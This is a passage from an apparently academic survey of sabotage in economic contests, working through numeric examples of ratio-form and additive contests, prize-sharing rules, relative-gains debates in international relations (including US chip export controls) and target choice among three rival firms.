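and this falls to zero in the example at r = 1.1. At r = 1.2, the formulas tell each firm to spend £30 million on effort and £25 million on sabotage for an even chance at £100 million. Each would rather stay at home. But if B stays at home, A can win with a token engine, and then B would want to come back with a slightly better one. There is no stable pair of fixed choices, so the firms have to randomise. The claim that the split tends to β to α whatever r is therefore applies only while r is low enough for the equilibrium to exist.

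Without sabotage, the same contest would have an equilibrium in fixed choices up to r = 2. Sabotage lowers this limit because it gives the firms a second way to turn money into a lead. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, the exponents on all the activities add up to the contest's overall decisiveness, and no equilibrium in fixed choices exists when that total is above 2. Here the total is r(α + β), and its limit in the example is slightly higher, at 2.2, because a firm gets the 1 in 1 + s for free.

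All this assumes that the firms choose effort and sabotage at the same time. In *Dynamic Multi-Activity Contests*, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2012) find that contestants always spend less if they see one another's long-run activities before choosing their short-run ones.

### Agreements and uneven skills

Without sabotage, firms with the costs in the example would each still spend £25 million on effort at r = 1, but each firm's expected profit would be £25 million instead of £5 million. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that, in multiplicative contests generally, adding an activity at which both sides are equally good leaves spending on the other activities unchanged and makes both sides poorer.

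Arbatskaya and Mialon also work out when a promise to abstain from an activity will fail. If B keeps its promise but A buys 2.5 units of sabotage, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 78% and its expected payoff from £25 million to about £40 million. The temptation to break the promise is greatest when the prize is large, the forbidden activity is cheap and effective, and the contest is otherwise close. They suggest that restrictions on lobbying may need courts to enforce them, and the same applies to a truce on sabotage.

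When the contestants have different skills, a ban on sabotage has less predictable effects. Suppose firm A pays £1 million for each unit of effort and firm B pays £4 million. In a clean contest, A wins 80% of the time and each firm spends £16 million on effort. Neither spends more because A doesn't need to fight hard and B has little hope of catching up. Now suppose sabotage is allowed and B is better at it, paying £2.5 million a unit while A pays £10 million. B's advantage in sabotage cancels A's advantage in effort, so each firm wins half the time and spends £25 million on effort.

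This fits Arbatskaya and Mialon's result that banning an activity reduces the other kinds of effort if the activity was making the contest more even. They conclude that, in that case, an organiser who wants more productive effort should not ban the unproductive activity. That advice makes sense for lobbying, which leaves the firms' products intact, but it would be very harmful for sabotage. In the example, the two firms' combined output falls from 20 in the clean contest to 5 in the dirty one, even though both spend more on effort.

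Firms also sabotage each other more in close contests. The gain from another unit of sabotage is proportional to $p_A p_B$, which is largest when the firms are evenly matched. At r = 0.5 and a price of £5 million, two equal firms buy 1.5 units each. If A builds engines well enough to win 80% of the time, they buy only 0.6 each. Liu and colleagues find the same tendency in their model of multiplicative sabotage. They also find that the more productive player isn't necessarily attacked more, and in our example the two firms attack each other equally. In their model, an employer should offer a smaller pay gap when sabotage is more effective and a larger one when it is more costly.

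### Contests where the damage adds up differently

Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, objects that multiplying activities together makes each one essential. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's contest, an efficient firm that does no lobbying is certain to lose to one that does both activities. The 1 in 1 + s avoids that problem for sabotage, because a firm that doesn't sabotage can still win. But Hausken's additive alternative is also plausible for some contests, and its results are almost the reverse.

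He keeps the ratio form but adds a contestant's activities together. In his example of a presidential campaign, the candidate hires speechwriters, canvassers and specialists in negative campaigning, and can do without any one of them. Suppose two candidates compete for a prize of £100 million at r = 1. If canvassing is the only activity and each £1 million buys one point, each candidate spends £25 million. If they can also buy attack advertising, which contributes $4\sqrt{x}$ points for £x million, each spends £4 million on it, gets 8 points and cuts canvassing to £17 million. Each candidate's total spending falls to £21 million, and their expected profit rises from £25 million to £29 million. Both gain because the attack advertising replaces canvassing that would have cost £8 million.

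Hausken also says that a contestant should use only the cheaper of two activities with the same exponent. This is right when returns are constant. When they diminish, as with the square root above, the contestant should use both, because the first pound spent on an unused activity brings a very large return.

*Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) models a four-player knockout tournament in which "doves" can only exert effort and "hawks" can also sabotage. A player's effective effort is its own effort minus the rival's sabotage, with a minimum of zero, whereas Hausken's activities all add to a contestant's own score. Effort has a constant unit cost, while the unit cost of sabotage rises as a player does more of it.

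A match between a hawk and a dove shows how much the type of damage matters. Suppose the prize is £100 million, r is 1, each unit of effort costs £1 million, and s units of sabotage cost £0.1s² million. The hawk buys 25 units of effort and 5 of sabotage. The dove buys 30 units of effort and loses 5 to the sabotage, which leaves it with 25. It replaces the lost units because each is still worth the £1 million it costs. Each side wins half the time, as in a clean contest, but the hawk expects £22.5 million and the dove £20 million, when both would expect £25 million without sabotage.

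If sabotage instead destroys a share of output, the hawk buys about 2.5 units of sabotage at the earlier price of £5 million a unit and wins 78% of the time. The dove can't simply replace the lost output by working harder, because sabotage destroys most of the extra output too. The dove cuts its effort from 25 units to about 17.

In the match with fixed damage, the dove's escape fails if sabotage costs half as much. The hawk then does better to destroy everything the dove has made, for about £61 million, and win with hardly any effort. Once again, neither player has a safe fixed plan.

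### What carries over from one form to another

The choice between the ratio form and the difference form explains only part of these differences. Taking logarithms of the outputs turns a ratio into a gap, so the ratio form is Hirshleifer's difference form applied to log output, with k equal to r. Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest "additive"?*, work out when two contests are the same game under different labels. They show that a large family of contests, including those in which luck multiplies effort, becomes Lazear and Rosen's additive contest after a change of variables. They also note that contestants in an additive contest treat sabotage like a second productive effort, as long as nobody targets particular rivals.

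The relabelling has to change the costs as well. In the ratio contest above, output is multiplicative and unit costs are constant. After taking logs, output is additive but costs rise exponentially, so the next small step always costs a fixed proportion of the total so far. A firm that balances the two activities must then keep its spending on them roughly in the proportion β to α. The quadratic curve in the additive examples rises more slowly, leaving more room for a cheaper activity to grow. So whether cheap sabotage takes over the budget depends on both the success function and the cost curve. Advice about prizes is similarly fragile, since Giebe and Gürtler find that two equivalent contests can call for opposite ways of dividing the prize money if the contestants' luck or skill varies in the same way in both.

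Some conclusions hold in the additive contest with quadratic costs, the contest with proportional damage and the hawk's match with the dove. A contestant still divides its money by comparing what a pound buys in each activity. Cheaper sabotage leads to more damage. A larger prize never reduces sabotage, but it doesn't always increase it. In the hawk's match with the dove, the hawk never buys more than 5 units of sabotage, however large the prize is, and spends any extra money on effort.

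The effect on the victim's effort varies much more. Two equal firms with separate budgets exert the same effort as before if the damage is proportional. They work harder if they can replace a fixed loss at constant cost, and less if effort and sabotage draw on the same hours. Neither falling nor steady effort is therefore a reliable sign of whether sabotage is present.

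## Fixed prizes and prizes that shrink when output is destroyed

In the engine contest, the winner collects £100 million even if its engine is poor. If firm A wrecks half of firm B's work, the government has a worse pair of engines to choose from, but the prize stays the same. Many other rewards depend on what the contestants produce. Business partners who ruin each other's work have less money to divide, and a company that wins a race to develop a drug usually earns more if the drug is good.

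### Four reward schemes

A fixed prize can go to a single winner, or the contestants can share it in proportion to their outputs. If the prize is not fixed, the contestants can share whatever they jointly produce, or the winner can receive a prize that depends only on its own output. *Contests with productive effort* (2014) gives research races as an example of the latter, where better performance makes winning worth more.

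In the table, A and B each have an output of 10, and every scheme pays A 10 on average. The ratio form, with decisiveness r, sets the firms' chances of winning or their shares, written $p_A$ and $p_B$. The last four columns show how much A's average reward rises per point, before costs, when A adds a little to its own output or removes a little of B's.

| Reward scheme | A's average reward | Adding, r = 1 | Removing, r = 1 | Adding, r = 2 | Removing, r = 2 |
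|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize of 20 for one winner | $20p_A$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed prize of 20, shared | $20p_A$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint output, shared | $p_A(y_A+y_B)$ | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Winner gets twice its own output | $2y_Ap_A$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

A prize that depends on the winner's own output makes effort more attractive, because a better engine raises both A's chance of winning and the prize A would win. But sabotage is worth as much to A as it would be with a fixed prize, because damaging B's engine doesn't make A's engine any worse.

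### Splitting a fixed prize

A risk-neutral contestant, meaning one that cares only about the average amount it receives, has the same incentives whether its score determines its share of the prize or its chance of winning all of it. Suppose A scores 30 and B scores 20. In a lottery contest with r = 1, A has a 60% chance of winning £100 million. If the government instead splits the money in proportion to the scores, A gets £60 million for certain. A's expected payoff is the same in both cases, so the same levels of effort and sabotage are best. Removing a point from B is worth about £1.2 million to A under either scheme.

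A government that now awards the whole contract to the higher-scoring bidder could still reduce sabotage by dividing it in proportion to scores, because this lowers the contest's decisiveness. In theory, a lottery with odds equal to those shares would reduce sabotage just as much.

People in laboratories treat the two differently. Sheremeta, Masters and Cason (2012), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, confirmed that lotteries and proportional prizes have the same Nash equilibrium, but their subjects put more effort into the lotteries and ended up with lower and more unequal payoffs. In an earlier experiment, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, let people decide whether to compete. Proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize, partly because they discouraged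 weaker contestants less.

These results concern effort, and the experiments do not test whether the chance of winning outright also makes people more willing to harm a rival. If it does, splitting the prize would reduce sabotage by more than the theory predicts.

### More winners, or a prize of one's own choosing

An organiser can also keep the prizes fixed and award more of them. Suppose A scores 20 against a strong rival with 30 and a weak one with 10. The organiser awards the first prize using the ratio form with r = 2, then uses the same rule to award a second, equal prize to one of the two remaining firms. A can remove five points from one rival.

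| A's choice | Chance of a prize if there is one | Chance of a prize if there are two |
|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 29% | 82% |
| Remove five points from the strong rival | 36% | 83% |
| Remove five points from the weak rival | 30% | 95% |

With one prize, A has to beat the strong rival, so it should attack that rival. With two prizes, A only has to avoid coming last, so its main competition is the weak rival.

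Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this for three contestants whose outputs are additive. Under standard assumptions about luck, a contestant does best to attack the favourite when second and third place pay the same, and the underdog when first and second place pay the same. In between, the better target depends on the gaps between the prizes and on how luck varies. A single prize tends to even out the contestants' chances, which makes it harder to identify the most capable one. Extra prizes can help by shifting attacks to weaker contestants.

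They do not stop the attacks. In Huang and colleagues' model, every contestant sabotages at least one opponent, because the first bit of sabotage costs almost nothing. In the example above, A's best attack gains it about 13 percentage points with two prizes and 7 with one.

Contestants do not sabotage each other in Chung's target-setting model, where they choose their own prizes and a larger prize raises the cost of each unit of effort. This holds even when one contestant is stronger, and in every subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each contestant's plan must still be its best choice at every later stage, so nobody can rely on an empty threat. Rising costs do not explain the absence of sabotage, because each additional unit of sabotage costs no more than the last.

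The model could fit researchers who can ask for a larger grant only by promising a harder project. It does not fit the engine contest, where the government sets the prize. It also would not fit firms that could ask for more money without promising more, since both firms would ask for as much as possible and then compete for a large fixed prize.

### Sharing what both sides make

Now suppose A and B form a joint venture. Each point of output earns the venture £1 million, and the firms divide the revenue according to the ratio form. If A sabotages B, A gets a larger share of a smaller total. Chowdhury and Gürtler call the fall in the total an indirect cost of sabotage, on top of the direct cost of carrying it out.

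When B loses a small amount of output, A's revenue changes, per point lost, by

$$\frac{r\,p_A p_B}{y_B}(y_A+y_B) - p_A$$

The first term is the gain from a larger share, and the second is A's part of the lost revenue. At equal outputs, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are both one half, and the expression simplifies to

$$\frac{r-1}{2}$$

So sabotage brings in extra revenue only if r is greater than 1. At r = 1 each firm receives what it made, whatever happens to the other. In the next table, both firms start with an output of 10, and B then loses one point to sabotage. The last column shows what A would receive from a fixed pot of 20 under the same rule. Money is in millions of pounds.

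| r | A's share afterwards | A's revenue | B's revenue | A's revenue from a fixed pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.3% | 9.75 | 9.25 | 10.26 |
| 1 | 52.6% | 10 | 9 | 10.53 |
| 2 | 55.2% | 10.50 | 8.50 | 11.05 |

At r = 2, the attack is worth making only if it costs less than about £0.5 million. Adding a point to A's output is worth about £1.5 million, so sabotage pays better than effort only if removing a point costs less than a third as much as adding one.

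A shared revenue also limits how much of B's output A wants to destroy. With a fixed prize in the ratio form, a firm that has started to destroy its rival's output may do best to destroy all of it. In the joint venture at r = 2, however, A's revenue peaks at about £12.1 million when B has 4.1 points left. If A destroys those too, it gets all the revenue, but that is only £10 million, the same as it earned before any sabotage.

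### Prizes that are partly fixed

Many real prizes have a fixed part and a part that depends on output. A joint venture might receive a government grant of V as well as its sales revenue. If the firms divide everything by the same rule, then at equal outputs sabotage raises A's income when

$$r > \frac{y_A+y_B}{V+y_A+y_B}$$

The right-hand side is the fraction of the money that comes from output. With outputs of 10 each, the threshold moves as follows.

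| Grant (V) | Fraction of the money from output | Sabotage raises A's income if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 60 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 180 | 10% | 0.1 |

Proportional sharing therefore removes the incentive to sabotage only if there is no grant. At r = 1, A receives its own output plus a share of the grant. Sabotaging B does not change A's output, but it increases A's share of the grant. With a grant of £20 million, destroying one of B's points raises A's income from £20 million to about £20.5 million.

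The same condition works for any prize that depends on total output. Let ε be the percentage by which the prize shrinks when total output falls by 1%. Between equal contestants, sabotage brings a gain, before its own cost, when r is greater than ε, and a point removed is worth

$$\frac{r-\varepsilon}{r+\varepsilon}$$

times as much as a point added. A fixed prize has an ε of zero, so the two are worth the same. Pure joint output has an ε of 1.

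Sometimes ε is negative, because competing uses up the prize. Two heirs who fight over an estate in court may pay their lawyers out of it. If A can stop B filing motions, A gets a larger share of a larger estate, so A gains from sabotage at any positive r. In *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak study both prizes that effort increases and prizes that it destroys. They give one contestant a head start and find that the underdog spends more.

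### Merit pay among partners

Beviá and Corchón (2006), in *Rational Sabotage in Cooperative Production with Heterogeneous Agents*, work out when producers who share their output will not sabotage one another. This depends on the technology, each producer's relative productivity, and how meritocratic the sharing rule is. They find that, other things being equal, meritocratic rules give producers more reason to sabotage than egalitarian ones.

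The joint venture without a grant shows how much this can cost. Suppose a firm pays £0.05e² million for e units of effort and £0.1s² million for s units of sabotage, which remove s points from the other firm.

| r | Effort | Sabotage | Output of each firm | Spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
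| 2 | 15 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 0.6 |

At r = 2 the firms produce more than at r = 1 but earn much less profit. Sabotage accounts for about £3.1 million of each firm's lost profit, and overwork for the other £1.3 million or so. An extra point earns the venture £1 million but earns the firm that makes it £1.5 million, partly at the other firm's expense, so each firm keeps adding points that cost more than they earn the venture. *Meritocracy, efficiency, incentives and voting in cooperative production* (Beviá and Corchón, 2018) lists overwork and sabotage as two limits on how meritocratic a cooperative should be. Voting is another, since members may choose an inefficient rule that suits them.

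An earlier version of the 2006 model, *Rational sabotage in cooperative production*, adds congestion as a factor. If two fishing crews share a lake, A can catch some of the fish that B doesn't. When the loss of some of B's work reduces the crews' combined effort by 1%, the total catch therefore falls by less than 1%. This means ε is below 1, and A has some reason to cut B's nets even under proportional sharing.

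Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in Beviá and Corchón's model, a producer who will not sabotage someone of a given ability will not sabotage anyone less able. The same pattern holds in the joint venture at r = 2. If A makes 10 points, it gains from damaging B only if B makes more than about 4.1. Below that, A would gain less from a larger share than it would lose from the smaller total.

But this protection can disappear when the rule favours small producers. At r = 0.5, if A makes 10 points and B makes 1, the rule gives A £8.4 million and B £2.6 million. A would get £10 million if B produced nothing, so A is subsidising B. A would probably try to end the partnership before it resorted to sabotage, but its incentive to sabotage is larger than any created by the loss of a single point between equals. This example also reverses the usual comparison between meritocratic and egalitarian rules,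 because at r = 2 A would lose money by wiping out so weak a partner.

The form of the rule matters as well as its generosity. If the firms instead split half the revenue equally and half in proportion to output, A would lose £0.25 million for every point B lost, however unequal the firms were.

### Spillovers and team bonuses

Rivals can benefit from each other's work without agreeing to share anything. William Baumol's *Innovation and strategic sabotage as a feedback process* (1992) considers an innovation race in which one firm can sabotage another's research. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the rival then loses profit, and society may lose the innovation and the benefits that would have spread from it.

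Some of those benefits might have reached the saboteur. In the original engine contest, each firm has an output of 25, and removing one of B's points raises A's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth £1 million. Suppose A can learn from B's published designs, so that each point of B's output is worth σ million pounds to A whoever wins. If removing a point costs £0.5 million, A gains from sabotage when

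$$\sigma + 0.5 < 1$$

A spillover of £0.5 million a point is therefore enough to protect B, but a smaller one is not, even if the public would lose far more. If each point of B's output benefits society by £3 million and only £0.3 million of that goes to A, A still makes a net gain of £0.2 million for each point it destroys.

An employer can create a similar effect with a team bonus. If two managers compete for a promotion and also receive a bonus for every point the team produces, a manager who sabotages the other loses part of the bonus. Unlike a spillover, the bonus pays for the manager's own output too, so it also encourages effort. Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019) model this combination in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*. In their theory, people help teammates less as the rewards for relative performance grow, and a bonus proportional to team output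 reduces this problem.

A larger competitive bonus is a less promising remedy. In a laboratory experiment on team production, Dutcher (2024, *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*) found that competitive pay generally did worse than noncompetitive pay, and that raising the bonus did not produce enough extra effort to make up for it.

Shared revenue, spillovers and team bonuses all protect B by making A poorer when B's output falls. They protect B less if A also values being ahead of B. In the joint venture at r = 1, destroying one of B's points leaves A with £10 million and B with £9 million. A gains nothing from this if it cares only about its own money, but it does gain if it also values being ahead.

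## Relative and absolute gains between states

In the joint venture, firm A could gain from sabotaging its partner if it valued being ahead. Some scholars of international relations think states value being ahead because no world government protects a state that falls behind. They call this lack of a central authority anarchy.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, criticised neoliberal institutionalists, who argue that international institutions can help states cooperate under anarchy. These theorists mostly assumed that states pursue absolute gains and so accept any agreement that makes them better off, however much their partners get. Grieco sided with the realists, who say that states also care about relative gains, because a partner that gains more may later use its advantage against them. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's claim that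 a state will turn down cooperation that brings it large benefits if it expects its partners to benefit more.

### A weight on the rival's payoff

Grieco also wrote the idea as a formula. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the two states' own payoffs, state A tries to maximise

$$\pi_A - \kappa(\pi_B - \pi_A)$$

where κ is A's sensitivity to gaps. Lieshout's replacement for this formula amounts to something simpler, A's own payoff minus a fraction k of its rival's:

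$$U_A = \pi_A - k\,\pi_B$$

This k is unrelated to the one in Hirshleifer's difference form. The two formulas rank A's options in the same way if k = κ/(1 + κ). A κ of 1 corresponds to a k of 0.5, and k stays below 1 however large κ is. A state that follows Grieco's formula will therefore pay something, but always less than £1, to cost its rival £1.

Grieco's formula allows some unequal deals that his prose implies a state would refuse. In Lieshout's example, a deal brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. With a κ of 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the first state, so it accepts. Lieshout considers this a defect, but it seems more like an improvement, since a state that refused every deal in which its partner did slightly better would have few partners. His better objection is that Grieco ignores what happens if the state refuses. For example, a state facing conquest should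 join an alliance that saves it, even if its ally gains far more.

Lieshout expects k to be largest between neighbours of similar strength. A state much stronger than its partner has less to fear from the partner's gains.

### Competing for a fixed prize

Suppose A and B compete to build a region's satellite navigation system, and winning is worth £100 billion more than losing. When A wins, it gains V and also denies V to B, so it values winning at (1 + k)V. Leaving out a constant, A's payoff is

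$$U_A = (1+k)\,p_A V - \text{A's costs} + k \times \text{B's costs}$$

If the states choose at the same time and sabotage affects only output, A cannot influence B's costs. A larger k then works like a larger prize. It raises the value of effort and sabotage in the same proportion, so it doesn't change how they compare.

The table uses the earlier additive contest with quadratic costs, setting $c_e = 0.05$ and $c_s = 0.1$. Both states have the same k, and money is in billions of pounds.

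| k | Effort spending | Sabotage spending | Sabotage's share | Each state's own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 33% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 33% | 16.25 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 33% | −10 |

When k is 1, each state spends £60 billion on an even chance of winning £100 billion. Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, prove that in ratio-form contests, too, the two contestants can only lose materially by putting a negative weight on each other's payoffs.

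Concern for relative gains can still lead to sabotage in contests where it begins only above a certain prize. In the earlier contest with proportional damage, a decisiveness of 1 and a unit cost of £5 billion would put that threshold at £20 billion. Two states competing for £15 billion would not sabotage each other if k were zero, but they would if k were above a third. When k is positive, A also benefits from sabotage that raises B's costs, for example by forcing it to rebuild a factory, even if A's own chance of winning stays the same.

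### When there is nothing to win

Now suppose A and B are each developing drought-resistant crops. Each point of output is worth £1.2 billion to the state that produces it, whatever the other achieves. There is no prize, so A has no reason to harm B unless it cares about B's payoff. A unit of effort adds a points to A's output and a unit of sabotage removes b points from B's, as before. But A now counts each point that B loses as only k of a point gained, so sabotage beats effort when

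$$\frac{k\,b}{c_s} > \frac{a}{c_e}$$

If £1 billion buys A one extra point or removes two of B's, the returns in billions of pounds are as follows.

| k | Value to A of £1 billion of effort | Value to A of £1 billion of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.45 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

When k is 0.4, sabotage does not cover its cost. It does at 0.45, but effort is still a better use of the money until k passes 0.5. In an additive contest for a fixed prize, sabotage at these prices would pay better than effort even if k were zero.

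Most dealings between states involve both relative and absolute gains. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that all gains are relative, because states fight over things they have to divide. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. Miller treats any goodwill that followed as a separate dividend. This separation works for land, which is a fixed prize, but less well for technology, where the dividend may be most of what is at stake.

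### Fear of force

Robert Powell argued in 1991 that a state can care about relative gains even if it does not value superiority for its own sake. As Miller explains, Powell thought that realists and liberals were arguing about which preferences to assume, a dispute that evidence about behaviour cannot easily settle. Economists avoid this problem by assuming that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and they explain its behaviour by the market it is in.

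In Powell's model, each state cares only about its own wealth, but a state that gains more from cooperation may be able to use those gains to attack the other. A state therefore avoids deals that favour its partner when fighting costs little, but can accept them when fighting costs so much that neither side would attack.

A simplified example gives a value for k. Suppose A and B are equally rich, and with probability q they will fight a war that destroys half of everything they own. The winner takes the rest, and their chances of winning follow the ratio form with wealth as output and r = 3. For small changes in wealth, each extra £1 for B then harms A as much as losing £q/2 of its own, so k = q/2. This makes k 0.05 if the chance of war is 10%, and 0.25 if it is 50%. A would accept a trade deal worth £1 billion to itself and £5 billion to B as long as the chance of war was below 40%. If war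 would destroy four-fifths of everything, k would be only about 0.14 even with a 50% chance of war.

On this view, a state can reduce its rival's incentive for sabotage by making war less likely or less rewarding. The view also implies that adding a separate k for fear of war to a model that already includes the war would count the same fear twice.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) continued the argument in a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons why states care about relative gains. For instance, a state that falls behind might lose bargaining power even if nobody ever fights.

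James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are unsure whether others want their territory. A state that arms to deter an attack has to pay for the weapons, which makes the existing peace less valuable to it. Its neighbours then have more reason to fear it and to arm in turn.

### More than two states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder between two states. This concern can even turn a situation in which they would cooperate into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states earn £4 billion each if both open their markets and £2 billion each if both stay closed. If only one opens, it earns £1 billion and the other earns £3 billion. Each state values an outcome at its own earnings minus k times the other's. When k is zero, each state does best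 to open if it expects the other to open. When k is 0.5, each state values opening together at £2 billion (4 − 0.5 × 4) but staying closed while the other opens at £2.5 billion (3 − 0.5 × 1). Each state then stays closed whatever the other does, although both would prefer opening together to both staying closed.

Snidal finds that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. Suppose A cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of its rivals, and a deal with B would bring A £2 billion and B £4 billion. If B is the only rival, A falls behind and refuses. If there are two rivals, their average gain is £2 billion and A is indifferent. If there are ten, the average is only £0.4 billion, so A gains £1.6 billion more than the average and accepts.

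The incentive for sabotage weakens in the same way. If A compares itself with the average of ten rivals, a point that one of them loses counts for only a tenth of a point. If there is no prize, sabotage is then better than effort only when the resources that would gain A one point could instead take more than ten points from a rival.

Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with a proof that his central result did not depend on those assumptions. But he allowed that relative gains can influence who cooperates with whom if a few states dominate international politics. If one state fears only one other, eight harmless states make little difference. His result is therefore less reassuring about the United States and China than about a region of ten similar states.

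### Selection for relative success

Contestants may also come to act as if they cared about relative gains because they copy whoever did best last time. In *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) study this kind of selection when the success function has the ratio form. They find that the surviving behaviour differs from Nash equilibrium, and that the contestants may together spend more than the prize is worth.

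In the original engine contest, both firms spend £25 million in Nash equilibrium and expect a profit of £25 million. If B raises its spending to £50 million, it wins two-thirds of the time, but its expected profit falls to £16.7 million. A's falls further, to £8.3 million, so B looks more successful and others copy it. Selection leads both firms to spend £50 million, as in a Nash equilibrium with a k of 1, and their combined spending equals the whole prize. If A then returned to £25 million, its expected profit would rise from zero to £8.3 million, but B's would rise to £16.7 million, so imitators would still prefer B's strategy. Biologists call it spite when an animal harms itself to harm another more, whether or not it bears any ill will.

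As in Snidal's argument, the number of competitors matters. With ten firms, each spends £9 million in Nash equilibrium and £10 million under selection, a much smaller difference than with two. *The Dark Side of the Force* extends the analysis to contests in which contestants don't know how many others will take part. They again exert more effort than in Nash equilibrium, and they overspend if participation is likely enough and the contest is decisive enough.

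These results are a weak guide to how states behave. Conquest rarely eliminates a state today, and a government can see that copying a rival's ruinous spending would ruin it too. The models also concern effort rather than sabotage, so they give reason to expect more sabotage only if states can sabotage their rivals and do so more when the stakes are higher.

### When a rival's technology is a threat

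Adam Smith, quoted by Lieshout, wrote that a neighbour's wealth, "though dangerous in war and politics, is certainly advantageous in trade". The same is true of a neighbour's technology. Suppose an advance is worth £10 billion to B and also brings A £3 billion through cheaper imports and published research. If k is 0.2, A counts this as a gain of £1 billion, because 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1. If k is 0.5, A counts it as a loss of £2 billion.

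A contest for a prize can reverse this result even if k is low. If the advance also cuts A's chance of winning a separate £100 billion contract by two percentage points, A loses another £2.4 billion when its k is 0.2. This loss makes the advance a threat to A, although the trade and research are worth as much as before.

American policy on computer chips involves both calculations. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the US government restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defended such controls in a January 2025 essay, warning that if China's AI matched America's, China could put it to military use. Powell gives essentially the same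 reason for states to care about relative gains.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

The disagreement is partly about k and partly about what China would do without American chips. Suppose a sale is worth £1 billion to the United States and the chips are worth £4 billion to China. If China has no substitute, the United States should sell only if its k is below 0.25. If China would otherwise make its own chips, worth £3 billion to it, China gains only £1 billion from the sale, and the United States should sell at any k below 1. Huang's argument is strongest if good Chinese substitutes will arrive soon, and Amodei's is strongest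 if the substitutes are poor and a temporary lead can bring lasting military advantage.

Refusing to sell one's own chips is closer to withdrawing help than to sabotage. The United States went further when it pressed the Dutch government to stop the company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. This pressure fits the definition of sabotage much better, because it left China with fewer suppliers than if China had never dealt with the United States.

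## Why strong contestants are attacked and how they respond

In most models, a firm with several rivals gains most by sabotaging the one most likely to win. Strong contestants who expect this may work less or hide how good they are.

### Choosing a target

Suppose the engines of firms A, B and C score 50, 30 and 20, and the government picks a winner by the ratio form with r = 1. If C destroys 1% of A's output, A's chance of winning falls by about a quarter of a percentage point. B and C pick up what A loses in proportion to their own chances, so C gets two-fifths of it, or 0.1 percentage points. In general, when contestant i destroys a small percentage of rival j's output, i's chance rises by about

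$$r\,p_i\,p_j \times \text{percentage destroyed}$$

Only $p_j$ depends on which rival $i$ attacks, so the best target is the rival most likely to win. The table shows how many percentage points each firm gains by destroying a fifth of one rival's output.

| Attacker | Attacks A | Attacks B | Attacks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| B | 3.3 | – | 1.3 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.3 | – |

If each firm attacks its best target, B and C both hit A, and A hits B. The scores become 32, 24 and 20. A's chance of winning drops from 50% to 42%, B's rises from 30% to 32%, and C's rises from 20% to 26%. C, the weakest firm, gains most because neither rival attacks it. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of a three-person duel, in which the best shooter may not be the most likely to survive because the other two aim at him first.

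The formula assumes that an attack destroys a percentage of the victim's output. If an attack removes a fixed number of points instead, the gain per point is $r\,p_i\,p_j/y_j$, and the best target depends on how decisive the contest is. At r = 1, C gains the same from taking five points off A or B. At r = 2, C still gains more by attacking A, but at r = 0.5 it gains slightly more by attacking B.

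### Equal chances for unequal firms

Münster finds that the strongest rival is also the best target in an additive contest. C wins only if it beats both A and B. A point taken off B is wasted if C then loses to A, which is quite likely. A point taken off A is less likely to be wasted, because C will probably beat B anyway. (The proof needs a technical condition on luck that most common distributions satisfy.)

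A much stronger result follows if each unit of sabotage removes the same number of points from any victim and its cost depends only on how much sabotage a firm does in total. If A were then likelier to win than B, C could improve its own chances at no extra cost by moving a unit of sabotage from B to A. C would keep shifting sabotage until A and B were equally likely to win. When every firm sabotages all its rivals, they must therefore all have the same chance of winning, however good their engineers are.

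To see how this affects a strong firm, suppose B and C pay 25% more than A for the same amount of effort or sabotage. The prize is £100 million and costs are quadratic. When all three firms have equal output, one more point of output raises a firm's chance of winning by one percentage point. The last two columns are in millions of pounds.

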